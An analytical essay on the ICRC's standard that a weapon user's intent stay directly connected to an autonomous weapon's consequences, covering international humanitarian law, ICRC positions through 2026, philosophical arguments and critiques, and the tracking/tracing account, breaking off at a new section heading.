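# Keeping Human Intent Connected to Consequences in Military AI Use

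## Where the standard comes from and what it says

A soldier can fire a missile at an armoured vehicle they have picked out at a particular street corner. The soldier can instead activate a munition that will search several square kilometres over the next few hours and strike any armoured vehicle that fits a technical description. A person starts the attack in both cases, but in the second they do not know which vehicle the munition will hit, when or where it will strike, or who will be nearby.

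The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation in Geneva that promotes the law of armed conflict. Its report *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) proposed an ethical standard for weapons that find their own targets. Under this standard, what the person using the weapon intends must stay directly and closely connected to what the weapon eventually does in a specific attack. That link ("the connection", for short) has since become one way of stating what human control over weapons is for.

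### The law and the weapons

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how armed conflict is fought, including whom and what a party may attack. Three of its principles matter most here. Distinction requires parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack expected to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The principle of precautions requires parties to take constant care to spare civilians, and to take every feasible step to avoid or at least reduce incidental harm to them.

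An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Activation is the last human act before the weapon can strike by itself. Its sensors then measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar reflections, and it strikes when the readings match a target profile, a general description of a type of target. The user is the person who plans, decides on or carries out the attack, usually a commander or an operator.

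A weapon can be autonomous without using artificial intelligence. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, a position paper first published in October 2025 and later updated, classes some systems that armed forces have used for years as autonomous: guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, active protection systems, certain loitering munitions (which circle over an area until they find a target) and mines. Armed forces typically use these weapons, except for mines, against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always under the watch of an operator who can intervene.

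Several related technologies fall outside the definition. A weapon that steers itself, or locks on to a target that a person has already chosen, is not autonomous in this sense. A cruise missile is not autonomous either, even if it flies a long way and arrives well after launch, because a person chose its target. Decision-support systems are also excluded because they give people information or recommendations, such as a list of proposed targets, but do not apply force themselves. However, the ICRC warned in 2018 that human authorisation means less when the person giving it relies too heavily on an algorithm's output.

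### The 2018 report

The ICRC had raised concerns about autonomous weapons since 2011 and held expert meetings on them in 2014 and 2016. Governments mostly discussed whether such weapons could comply with the law, and many treated ethics as secondary. The ICRC therefore brought fourteen outside experts to Geneva on 28 and 29 August 2017 for a round table on the ethical questions. They included the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Alexander Leveringhaus, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch. Neil Davison of the ICRC's arms unit prepared the report, which came out on 3 April 2018. It summarises the discussion and adds further research. The conclusions are the ICRC's own, and the participants did not necessarily share them.

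By then states were speaking of "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" human control, but had not settled what any of these terms required. The ICRC proposed an ethical standard under which the kind and degree of control must ensure that people really make the decisions to use force and remain morally responsible for them. In its view, this requires a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between "the human intent of the user" and the eventual consequences of the weapon's operation "in a specific attack".

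That formula counts only the user's intent, so the good intentions of an engineer or a defence ministry cannot substitute for it. It also concerns consequences, which may not be what the user intended even when the weapon works exactly as designed. The reference to a specific attack seems to exclude very general aims, such as wearing down the enemy's armoured forces over the coming month.

The ICRC's wording varies somewhat. One passage of the report links human intention to the weapon's "eventual operation", which is a weaker demand than a link to its consequences. Another refers to the human "rationale" for activating the weapon. In a summary for its law and policy blog, the ICRC dropped the word "direct" and asked for a "sufficiently close connection". These differences hardly matter in a general discussion, but they would be important to anyone checking a particular weapon against the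 standard. The fullest version appears in both the executive summary and the closing section of the report, so it is the natural one to treat as the ICRC's test.

### Why activation is not enough

The ICRC has said it is "not enough" to argue that human intent is present in the use of an autonomous weapon because people designed it, sent it into the field and switched it on. Practically any weapon would pass that test, because it requires only that people were involved at some point before the strike, not that anyone had reasons for this strike in these circumstances. The concern about reasons rests on moral arguments about agency, responsibility and dignity.

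A soldier who lays and arms a landmine knows exactly where it is, but not who or what will set it off, or when. The ICRC suggested that one could see this as "a primitive form of delegating the decision to kill and injure". It also pointed out that the United States Department of Defense's law of war manual describes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

Time is a large part of the problem, because the longer a weapon stays active, the less its user knows about the circumstances in which it will strike. A mine stays active indefinitely unless a mechanism destroys or disables it, and the soldier who laid it cannot switch it off. According to the ICRC, this lack of control over the active period contributed to the indiscriminate effects of anti-personnel mines and to the eventual ban on them. The same reasoning applies to newer weapons to varying degrees, since much more can change during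 two days of loitering than during a ten-minute flight.

The comparison also shows that the connection between intent and consequences is separate from technical sophistication. A pressure-triggered mine is about as simple as a weapon can be, and its mechanism is largely predictable, but the soldier who lays it cannot predict whom it will harm. Better engineering would make the mine detonate more reliably when someone steps on it, but would not help the soldier predict who that will be.

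Some experts object to the analogy. They distinguish an "automated" device, which either goes off or does not, from an "autonomous" one that chooses between targets, and they are concerned only about systems that run on complex algorithms. The ICRC answered that no clear technical line separates the two and that both can take over a decision from a person. That seems right, but the mine is an extreme case because it lacks the supervision and short active periods that are normal for most other autonomous weapons now in use. It shows how the connection between intent and consequences can fail even when a human has undoubtedly activated the weapon, but not that the connection fails whenever a weapon picks its own target.

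### Predictability, reliability and what the standard leaves open

If activating a system is not enough to connect the user's intent to the result, something else must help connect them. For this, the ICRC relied heavily on two properties, predictability and reliability. Predictability is how well the user can know what the system will do, and with what effects, in given circumstances. Reliability is how consistently the system works as intended, without failures or unintended effects. Both depend on the surroundings as well as the machine, so the same weapon is easier to predict in the open sea than in a town.

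Machine learning reduces predictability the most. If a system keeps learning after testing, the tests no longer describe the system that will be used. The ICRC wrote that if such a system were used for targeting, the link between intent and outcome "would effectively be severed". This is the report's clearest example of a weapon that fails the standard outright.

Yet the ICRC did not consider predictability sufficient. A weapon might attack enemy soldiers very consistently and still raise ethical concerns, because nobody decided to attack any of them in particular. A good test record is therefore evidence that human intent is connected to the consequences, but it is not enough to establish that connection.

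The ICRC proposed this as an ethical standard. States did not negotiate it, and no court applies it as law. The ICRC ties it loosely to the law through the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 under which "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people in cases no treaty covers. Lawyers disagree over whether the clause is a binding test for weapons or only a moral guideline, so the clause alone cannot make the standard a legal rule.

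According to the ICRC, the standard "does not necessarily exclude autonomy in weapon systems", although it will require limits. The report says these limits might concern human supervision and the ability to deactivate the weapon, predictability and reliability, the task, the type of target, the environment, the duration of operation and the area covered. It gives no values for any of them, such as a maximum duration or area.

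The ICRC acknowledged that it had not settled "how close this connection must be" or what form it should take. Some people in the wider debate doubt that anyone can find the exact point at which a decision passes from a human to a machine. They would rather states agree on the principle of a minimum level of control, and then work out where in the process people need to step in. The standard is best understood in a similar way, as a general direction for setting limits.

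### From an ethical standard to a legal argument

An ICRC proposal can matter without being law. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich, told Defense One (2021) that the organisation's word "carries a lot of weight" and that its positions had greatly affected the bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. He was reacting to a change in the ICRC's approach. Until then, it had urged states to set limits on autonomous weapons without saying whether these should be treaty rules, policy standards or shared practices.

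On 12 May 2021 the ICRC (2021) answered that question by calling for new binding law. It recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force against persons. For all other autonomous weapons, the law would limit their targets, the duration, area and scale of their use, and the situations in which forces may use them. It would also set requirements for supervision and deactivation.

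The 2018 formula does not appear in these recommendations, but they show its influence. The ban on unpredictable weapons would rule out those whose users could not form a realistic intention about the outcome. The limits on time and area are partly meant to allow human judgement "in relation to a specific attack", which echoes the earlier wording. The ICRC had also become firmer on weapons that target people. In 2018 it had said that ethical concerns would "perhaps" preclude them, but now it called for a prohibition on both ethical and legal grounds.

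The ICRC's 2021 position would restrict autonomous anti-tank weapons without banning them, even though these weapons can kill the crews, and the user has chosen those deaths no more specifically than the deaths of soldiers on foot. The ICRC accepted that its ethical concerns extend to any autonomous weapon that endangers people, but held that they are most acute when a person is the target. That may well be a sensible place for a treaty to draw the line, but the idea of the connection does not explain it on its own.

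In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric added a deadline to the call for a treaty, asking governments to conclude negotiations by 2026, according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC makes much the same recommendations for different reasons. It leaves ethics and the Martens Clause outside the paper's scope, while adding that states must still address the ethical concerns, and argues from the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. These rules bind human beings, who have to judge each attack in its context. Users of autonomous weapons do not know exactly what will trigger a strike, or when or where, so they must assess every possible strike before activation. They can do this only if strict limits keep the range of outcomes small.

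In one of the paper's examples, a weapon that responds to the signature of a particular type of enemy submarine is unlikely to mistake a merchant ship for one. In another, a weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may well strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC would therefore limit autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, which are objects such as tanks and warships that are military in themselves and not only because of their present use or location. Human targets are harder still, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded within seconds, and a general profile is unlikely to cover all the ways that might look.

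The legal argument has a practical advantage, since it starts from rules that states already accept. In 2018 the ICRC observed that many states were more comfortable discussing legal compliance than ethics. But the law requires the user to be able to know enough at activation to be satisfied that any resulting strike would be lawful, while the ethical standard requires the user's intent to extend to the particular strike. A commander who activates a weapon to hunt enemy warships for two weeks in an empty stretch of ocean might have good grounds to expect only lawful strikes while having no particular ship or moment in mind. The ICRC allowed for this in 2018 when it wrote that uncertainty can separate intent from consequences "even if the resulting attack is lawful". On that reading, the ethical standard can require more than the law does.

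The ICRC does not claim that existing law is sufficient either. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August for the government experts who discuss these weapons at the UN, proposes treaty wording for the ban on weapons triggered by people and for the restriction to military objectives by nature. It describes such rules as "additional and complementary to existing IHL". In an advocacy paper the same month, the ICRC (2026) repeated that its aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons".

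Moral language returned alongside the legal case in a joint appeal on 25 August 2026, in which Guterres and Spoljaric warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line", which they identified as machines autonomously targeting humans. States did not meet the 2026 deadline, and on 20 November the ICRC (2026) expressed regret that they had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Four days later, in *ICRC president*, a statement to the UN Security Council, Spoljaric (2026) again insisted that no weapon or technology should put warfare beyond human control.

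## Why require the connection: the arguments and the replies

A standard that can rule out attacks the law would allow needs its own justification. The ICRC offered three overlapping ones: killing should be a human decision, somebody has to bear moral responsibility for it, and how a person dies matters as well as the death itself. Philosophers and lawyers have criticized all three. Some also object more generally that autonomous weapons might one day kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, and that this could matter more than how anyone reached the decision.

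### Human agency

The argument from agency runs roughly like this:

1. Decisions to kill, injure or destroy should be human decisions.
2. A particular attack is a human decision only if someone applies their intent to it.
3. The user of an autonomous weapon gives only a general instruction, and so does not apply intent to each attack.
4. These attacks are therefore not human decisions, unless limits on the weapon bring the user's intent close enough to each of them.

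Hardly anyone disputes that killing should be a human decision, but some deny that autonomous weapons take that decision away from people. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that such a weapon only executes targeting rules that people wrote before activation and does not decide anything itself. In his view, when it kills, the people who chose the kinds of target have decided to kill.

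This is a fair correction to talk of robots deciding who lives and dies, but most of the argument still holds, because the ICRC is concerned with what the human decided, not whether the machine has a mind. A commander who wants a munition to destroy any armoured vehicle in a valley has made a decision, but has not considered the specific vehicle that the munition eventually hits.

Heller's better reply is that the same complaint would rule out much of ordinary warfare. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, pursues any submarine within its range once a helicopter crew has dropped it on a sonar contact. The Cold War CAPTOR mine listened for the sound of Soviet submarines and fired a torpedo at any that came close enough. Ground troops shoot at suspected positions to make an enemy move or fire back. They use barrage fire to fill an area, and distributed fire when they do not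 know exactly where in it the enemy is. In these cases armed forces attack a space and presume that whatever they hit there is a legitimate target, and they have done this for decades without much ethical objection.

The examples differ, though. A crew that drops a torpedo on a sonar contact has reason to think a submarine is there now. Gunners who fire a barrage do not know which soldiers they will hit, but they choose the place and time, and their shells land soon afterwards. CAPTOR is much closer to a landmine, since it could wait for a submarine that nobody had yet detected. Its long acceptance is weak evidence that it was acceptable, because armies also used anti-personnel mines for a long time before most states banned them.

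The examples do refute a strict reading of the argument, on which the user must have an individual target in mind, since artillery fire would often fail that test. A more defensible version requires the user to have reasons for using force in the particular circumstances, and to know enough about those circumstances that the reasons will probably still hold when the weapon strikes. Area fire can meet that condition, but a munition that loiters over a road for two days may well fail to meet it.

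The philosopher Nathan Wood, in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026), would allow more than this. He distinguishes "will-extending" systems from "will-offloading" ones. A weapon extends its user's will if the user understands it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and can narrow the possible outcomes by choosing the place, time, sensors and target profile. Suppose a commander wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and deploys a system that can do so. The commander wanted to destroy each vehicle the system destroys, even though no human could intervene after launch. An analyst who approves an algorithm's proposed targets out of deference has offloaded their will onto the software, even though a human makes every final choice. Wood therefore judges control by whether people set the rules that the weapon follows, and he calls a demand for direct control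 over each attack "a ban in disguise".

The grid-square example works because the commander wants every vehicle there destroyed. But most general intentions have unstated exceptions. The commander would probably not want to destroy a vehicle whose crew was climbing out to surrender, or one that had just stopped beside a column of refugees. Such cases are rare in a small area over a short time, and the commander can largely rule them out beforehand. Over a whole district and several days they become likely, and the general intention is no longer a good guide to what the commander would want. Wood accepts something close to this, since he thinks responsible use will demand narrow limits on time and area, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. In practice, his position is closer to the ICRC's than his complaint about disguised bans suggests.

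### Moral responsibility

The ICRC's second argument concerns what someone could say afterwards to justify a death:

1. People who use lethal force must be able to justify it, and not merely explain how it happened.
2. A match between sensor data and a target profile explains why the weapon struck someone, but it is not a reason for striking that person at that moment.
3. If nobody had a reason for striking that person in those circumstances, nobody can give a justification.
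4. Moral responsibility therefore requires that the user's intent reach the specific attack.

If someone asks why a particular soldier died, "his outline matched the profile" gives a cause, but not a reason that other people can examine and reject, such as "he was carrying shells to a gun that was firing on the town." The ICRC held that this exchange of reasons establishes moral responsibility and helps people feel justly treated.

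The political philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus argues that a soldier with a lawful target in view can still choose not to attack, perhaps because the enemy is plainly no danger to anyone just then, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks when the data match its target criteria. In *What's so bad about killer robots?* (2016), he accepted that these weapons execute targeting decisions made by their human programmers, but still thought it wrong to replace human agency with artificial agency in warfare. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), he explains more exactly that humans lose the ability to revise a decision to kill once the machine delivers the force. This objection applies even if the weapon makes no mistakes, so it is harder to answer than most complaints about unreliable technology.

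Still, nobody can call back a bullet or an artillery shell either. The difference is again one of time, because a gunner gives up the chance to reconsider for seconds or minutes, while the user of a loitering weapon may give it up for hours. A commander can also justify strikes in advance. If intelligence shows that an armoured column will attack through a valley tonight, that is a good reason to strike each tank that enters it, as long as the night goes roughly as expected. The ICRC is right that a profile match does not justify a strike by itself, but the user may have other reasons for the strike.

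In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon were involved in an atrocity. The argument philosophers have drawn from this question starts from the premise that killing in war is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for it. The programmer could not foresee everything the weapon would do, the commander could not control it, and blaming or punishing a machine makes no sense. If that leaves nobody responsible, there is a "responsibility gap", and using the weapon is wrong.

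Leveringhaus thinks this argument is fairly easy to debunk. The people who deploy the weapon know that it may do something unexpected, and they choose to impose that risk on everyone in its path, so it would be odd to excuse them when the risk materialises. A military can also make someone responsible in advance for supervising the system. Many philosophers also hold that killing in war is permissible because of what the target has done, whether or not anyone can hold the attacker responsible. Wood compares the user to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier knows that civilians might be inside and cannot predict where the fragments will go, but that uncertainty does not remove the soldier's control of the grenade or responsibility for throwing it.

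These replies refute the claim that nobody would be responsible for anything, but they do less to show that someone is responsible in the way the ICRC wanted. Suppose a commander sends out a weapon that cannot tell tanks from bulldozers, and it kills a driver on a building site. We can blame the commander for recklessly taking that risk, but nobody had a reason for killing the driver, so nobody can give one.

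How much the user knew is therefore crucial. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), discuss two philosophers who think that commanders can stay responsible without watching each strike. Susanne Burri's answer is that a conscientious commander deploys the weapon only where they can identify conditions sufficient to make lethal force permissible. Johannes Himmelreich offers a definition of the control they need. A commander controls an outcome if there is some order they can give that meets two conditions:

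- if they gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Himmelreich allows that a commander may control only the probability of a result, so the definition does not require certainty. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that commanders can be confident of meeting it only if the real battlefield resembles the one they picture. Their example is Israel's Harpy NG, which can fly over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars. In that time the enemy may drive a mobile radar up to a school or a hospital. The commander could then plausibly say that they had neither intended nor foreseen the result, which is a separate question from whether a court could convict them. On this account a gap in responsibility is a real possibility, but it comes from long missions in changeable places rather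 than from autonomy as such. A gap is much less likely with a weapon that shoots down shells above a military base.

### Dignity

In 2016 Christof Heyns, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, told government experts in Geneva that machines with the power to determine when and where to use force would reduce people to "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". The thought behind this is older than any computer, and one can put it as an argument:

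1. People have a dignity that limits how others may kill them, and this holds even for enemy soldiers whom the law allows others to kill.
2. To respect that dignity, a human being must deliberately choose to use force against the person.
3. When a weapon fires because sensor data fit a profile, nobody has made that choice about the person it kills.
4. The killing therefore violates the person's dignity, however accurate the weapon and however lawful the target.

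Sparrow (2016) similarly argued in *Robots and respect* that even in war we have to acknowledge the personhood of the people we deal with, and that the absence of human intention from an attack "appears profoundly disrespectful".

Many people share the feeling. The ICRC cited a 2017 survey that asked the American public and Dutch defence ministry staff, both military and civilian, to compare autonomous weapons with human-operated drones that had the same consequences. Loss of dignity was one of the main objections to the autonomous weapons, and the defence staff were about as concerned about it as the public. A survey can't show that this intuition is correct, however.

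Heller replies that most modern killing is just as impersonal. The people beneath a B-52 at 25,000 feet are nameless and faceless to its crew. In "signature strikes", drone operators kill groups of men whose behaviour fits a pattern, without knowing who they are. The victim of a long-range strike usually cannot tell whether a person or a machine aimed the weapon. Heller adds that a human killer is not obviously preferable, citing the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh's point that victims may feel more anguish if they know the killer could take pity and will not. The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin notes that a machine would at least not kill out of hatred for someone's race or religion.

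Leveringhaus doubts the dignity argument for a different reason. In conventional just war theory, combatants have no moral claim that the enemy refrain from attacking them, and they have much less protection than civilians against being treated as a means to an end. Anyone who says that an autonomous weapon violates a soldier's dignity therefore has to explain how this differs from the treatment that the theory already permits.

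Sparrow himself conceded, in a passage that Heller quotes, that one might see a robot as a tool with which one person tries to kill another, "albeit an indeterminate other". The relationship that respect requires could then hold between the officer who releases the weapon and the people it kills.

The comparison with bombers shows that impersonal killing predates autonomous weapons, but not that it is acceptable. Signature strikes in particular have drawn heavy criticism. Someone who takes dignity seriously can object to these earlier forms too, but must then accept that the argument applies far beyond autonomous weapons, including to practices that few governments would give up. Of the three arguments, this one depends most on a premise that people either find compelling or do not. Heller makes a similar point about objections of this kind: "There is no way to rebut such arguments."

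### The argument from better results

All three arguments concern the process by which someone dies, while the usual case for autonomous weapons concerns how many people die. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, an early proponent of that case, started from human soldiers' poor record of obeying the laws of war. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, he suggested that machines might do better because they feel no fear, anger or frustration, could follow more cautious rules for opening fire, and might aim more precisely. Arkin also warned of "daunting problems", above all in building software that could distinguish targets from non-targets, and he did not take success for granted. Machine perception has improved greatly since then, so his argument is harder to dismiss now.

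Heller's central point is that autonomous weapons should be compared with real soldiers. He argues that critics tend to imagine a human who sees clearly and reasons calmly, whereas decades of psychological research describe people who are tired, frightened, angry and biased, and whose judgment worsens under pressure. If machines came to comply with the law better than such people, refusing to use them would mean accepting more civilian deaths for the sake of a better process. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object to autonomous weapons on principle because they hold that such a weapon cannot act for the right reasons, but they concede that a cut in civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override their objection.

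Nobody has shown that requiring a connection between intent and consequences would lead to such harm, though the requirement would be hard to defend if it did. The ICRC observed that precision depends on how people use a weapon as well as on its design, and that a precise weapon with bad information about its target offers no protection. It called claims of reduced risk to civilians contentious because they lack evidence. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that a machine that does better than soldiers on average may still do worse in some situations, because it makes different kinds of mistakes. When researchers deliberately tried to fool image-recognition systems, one mistook a school bus for an ostrich, an error that a human would catch at once. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that a person should stay involved as a "fail-safe actor". Any count of the consequences must also include wars that might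 not otherwise happen. If fewer soldiers and civilians die, governments may find it easier to go to war. Heller regards this as the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, although he says it also applies to most weapons developed in the past century.

People who make this argument also tend to compare a frightened soldier with an unrestricted machine, but there are options in between. A munition that steers itself accurately onto a target within a few minutes, in an area the commander has just examined, would offer much of the promised precision and keep the connection fairly close. Better results count against the standard only where the additional hours or square kilometres of autonomy would themselves save lives. There may be such cases, but people who make the argument would have to identify them.

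Heller recommends replacing human control during an attack with "meaningful human certification", a term from the engineer M. L. Cummings. People would choose lawful targets or types of target beforehand, and would confirm that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could. They would have time to think, and would avoid the overload and misplaced trust in machines that affect operators during combat. This is a real advantage, but people who certify an attack in advance can judge only the circumstances they expect, and the longer they leave between certification and strike, the less their judgement applies to the actual circumstances of the strike.

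### Why predictability is not enough when people are the targets

The ICRC objected even to a hypothetical weapon that recognised enemy combatants without error, never struck a civilian and always behaved as its user expected, though it highly doubted that anyone could build one.

The user of this weapon would know exactly what kind of person it was going to kill. But they would not have considered whether there was a good reason to kill any particular one of those people at the time of the attack, and nobody would have the chance to decide against it. More testing could not supply that judgement or restore the option of holding fire. The objection is much weaker for a weapon that destroys an unattended radar, because nobody there is owed a reason. It applies in part when the target is a tank with a crew inside.

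Leveringhaus comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. In his view, the arguments from responsibility, dignity and agency do not show that autonomous weapons are morally repugnant, even those programmed to kill people. He thinks the problem with present autonomous weapons is that they are too unpredictable. He worries more about the people a weapon kills as a side effect than about the combatants its user means to kill. If he is right, better engineering could remove most of the problem.

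The disagreement is about whether the chance to spare a lawful target has moral value of its own. A weapon that attacks only lawful targets deprives enemy soldiers of nothing they were owed if they have no claim to mercy. But if it matters that someone could have let them live, good test results don't make up for losing that possibility. Weapons trials cannot settle this disagreement, and it probably explains why people who agree about the technology can still disagree about banning weapons aimed at people.

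### Tracking and tracing

Someone who accepts all three arguments still needs an account of what sort of human control would satisfy them. The most influential philosophical account is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision-making process that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a phobia causes their own phobic behaviour but does not control it in the relevant way, because even a very good reason would not change it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which a person acts, and from this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

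They call one of them tracking. The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They borrowed the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief must vary with the truth and not merely happen to be true. Take a commander who would call off an attack if there were children at the target. The system tracks that reason only if the following would hold across a good range of situations:

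- if children were present, the system would register them and the attack would stop;
- if no children were present, the system would not register any.

Good test results do not guarantee tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without fail but was actually detecting snow in the background of the wolf pictures. A target-recognition system could also perform very well in tests by relying on the background, then fail in a different landscape. Tracking does not have to be perfect, and a later paper by Santoni de Sio and colleagues, *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, treats it as a matter of degree.

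The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to meet two demands. They must be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold them responsible. A drunk driver may be incapable of control at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also show how tracing can fail without bad intentions. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets both demands.

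The account agrees with the ICRC that a human's presence alone is little evidence of control. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop but not in control. Both also connect control to moral responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that a robot built with 2018 technology would not be under meaningful human control if it initiated attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment.

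In other respects their account is more permissive. The ICRC's test concerns the user's intent, whereas tracking can be satisfied by the reasons of designers, programmers, legislators or policymakers. If engineers built a weapon that reliably avoided firing near hospitals, it could track a relevant human reason even if its operator had never thought about hospitals. Tracing requires only one suitable person, who may be far from the attack in space and time, and neither condition requires closeness. A careful planner could therefore satisfy both conditions even when the ICRC would say that the user's intent was no longer connected to the particular strike.

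Neither standard guarantees good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They count this as meaningful human control because the weapon serves the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. The ICRC's test does not require good intentions either, but it might exclude this attack if the commander had left it to chance whom the weapon would hit.

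Wood thinks that tracking is too strict a requirement. A thermostat set to 72 degrees Fahrenheit does not respond to the fact that a visiting colleague falls ill in the cold, yet its owner controls it. No law requires weapons to respond to moral reasons, either. Part of the answer is that, as Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, the "system" in this theory includes a device and the people and institutions around it. An owner who can reset the thermostat therefore provides the responsiveness that the device lacks. Wood anticipates something like this and imagines a thermostat that the owner can adjust only in the morning. He says it is still under control and the owner has simply been forgetful. That may be reasonable for an office, but with weapons, the ICRC was worried about the hours when nobody can respond to new reasons.

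Kozlovski raises a difficulty for tracking, which seems to assume that the relevant reasons, once weighed, favour one course of action. Sometimes they do not. A commander may have strong reasons both to destroy a bridge and to spare the family sheltering beside it, with no common scale on which to compare them. Even a perfectly responsive system would then have no uniquely correct answer to follow, and somebody would have to choose. Kozlovski also distinguishes being accountable, or a fair target for blame, from being answerable, or able to explain and justify what happened. An officer who signs for an autonomous weapon can accept blame for whatever it does, but would have to know why a particular strike was right in order to answer for it.

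## Turning the wording into a test with numbers

Someone must settle what the ICRC's sentence means before a reviewer can judge whether an attack keeps intent and consequences "sufficiently" connected. The sentence leaves open whose intent counts, how specific that intent must be, which consequences it must cover, what counts as one attack, and how "direct" differs from "close". A strict reading of some of these points would rule out every autonomous weapon, and a loose one would allow nearly all of them.

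### Whose intent

The ICRC's formula refers to the user, but an attack often has several. A general orders that no enemy armour may cross a river tonight, a staff officer chooses the munition and draws the search area, and an operator launches the weapon. Engineers had already written the target profile. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, accepts that a weapon can have several users and that people exercise control at many stages, from early research to launch. But it holds that involvement at earlier stages cannot replace judgement at the point of use. An engineer can write an excellent target profile without knowing that a refugee camp will later stand in the search area.

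Roff's 2016 briefing paper with Richard Moyes of the disarmament group Article 36, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, narrows the choice further. It places the required control at the tactical level, where commanders direct individual attacks, so an order from a distant headquarters would not be enough. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), by contrast, proposes replacing talk of human control with talk of human command. It takes control to mean that an operator directly oversees the system and can intervene, and it finds something paradoxical in fielding autonomous systems and then restricting them to satisfy that demand.

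The commander's reasons are usually the ones that justify the attack. But a commander who set the purpose in the morning may know less about the valley at dusk than an operator with a live video feed, and the operator may not know the purpose. Before the weapon is activated, either one person must know both the reason for the attack and the present situation, or the people who know each must be talking to each other. A workable rule is to question the last person who can still change the mission's settings or refuse to activate the weapon. If that person cannot explain why the attack is needed now, the commander's intent has probably been lost. This test is stricter than the tracing condition discussed earlier, which a designer could satisfy.

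### How specific the intent must be

A user's intention might take any of these forms:

- to destroy this vehicle, at that corner, now;
- to destroy any vehicle of this type, in this area, during this period;
- to destroy the enemy's armour wherever it may be.

Requiring an intention to destroy a particular vehicle would exclude all autonomous weapons by definition, which goes further than the ICRC did. Practically everyone who launches an anti-tank weapon intends to destroy enemy armour in general, so requiring only that would be too weak. The test therefore has to define the intention by type of target, area and period, and the main dispute is how narrow these must be.

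Narrowing a target profile has a different effect from narrowing the area or period. The ICRC observed that the description given to a weapon may be as general as "an armoured vehicle" or may specify a certain type, and that the user has not picked the target in either case. With a more exact description, fewer other things match, but the user still does not know whether the vehicles will be attacking, retreating or trying to surrender. A commander who expects an armoured column in a valley tonight has a reason to strike each tank that enters the valley. Another commander could use the same profile to hunt that model of tank anywhere in the province this week, without any such reason.

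To check this, a reviewer can pick several strikes the weapon might make, such as the earliest, the latest, and the one nearest a village, and ask the user to justify each. If the user's only justification for the latest strike is that the target would match the profile, the intention was too general.

### Which consequences

The law already requires users to look beyond the strike itself. The narrowest reading would check only that the munition destroyed a tank, as the user wanted, and would ignore the family in the car behind it. According to the ICRC's position paper, users must consider all direct and indirect harm to civilians that is reasonably foreseeable when they plan the attack and activate the weapon. This includes "reverberating" effects, such as a hospital losing power because a strike damaged a substation. The ICRC sets no limit of time or distance on these effects, provided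 that the attack causes them and the user could reasonably foresee them.

The benefit of a strike is also one of its consequences. The ICRC points out that the military advantage of destroying the same kind of object changes with the wider situation. Destroying a tank may matter a great deal while its battalion is attacking, but hardly at all two days later when the battalion has withdrawn.

The word "intent" fits side effects badly, because a commander who accepts a risk to the family in the car does not intend to harm them. The connection can mean ordinary intent for the target, but for everything else it has to mean that the user foresaw the harm, as far as anyone reasonably could, and judged that the attack was justified in spite of it. Reasonable foreseeability seems the right limit to borrow from the law, since no one can foresee everything. But a user who knows very little also foresees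 very little, so a reviewer should ask what the user could have found out as well as what they knew.

### One attack or many

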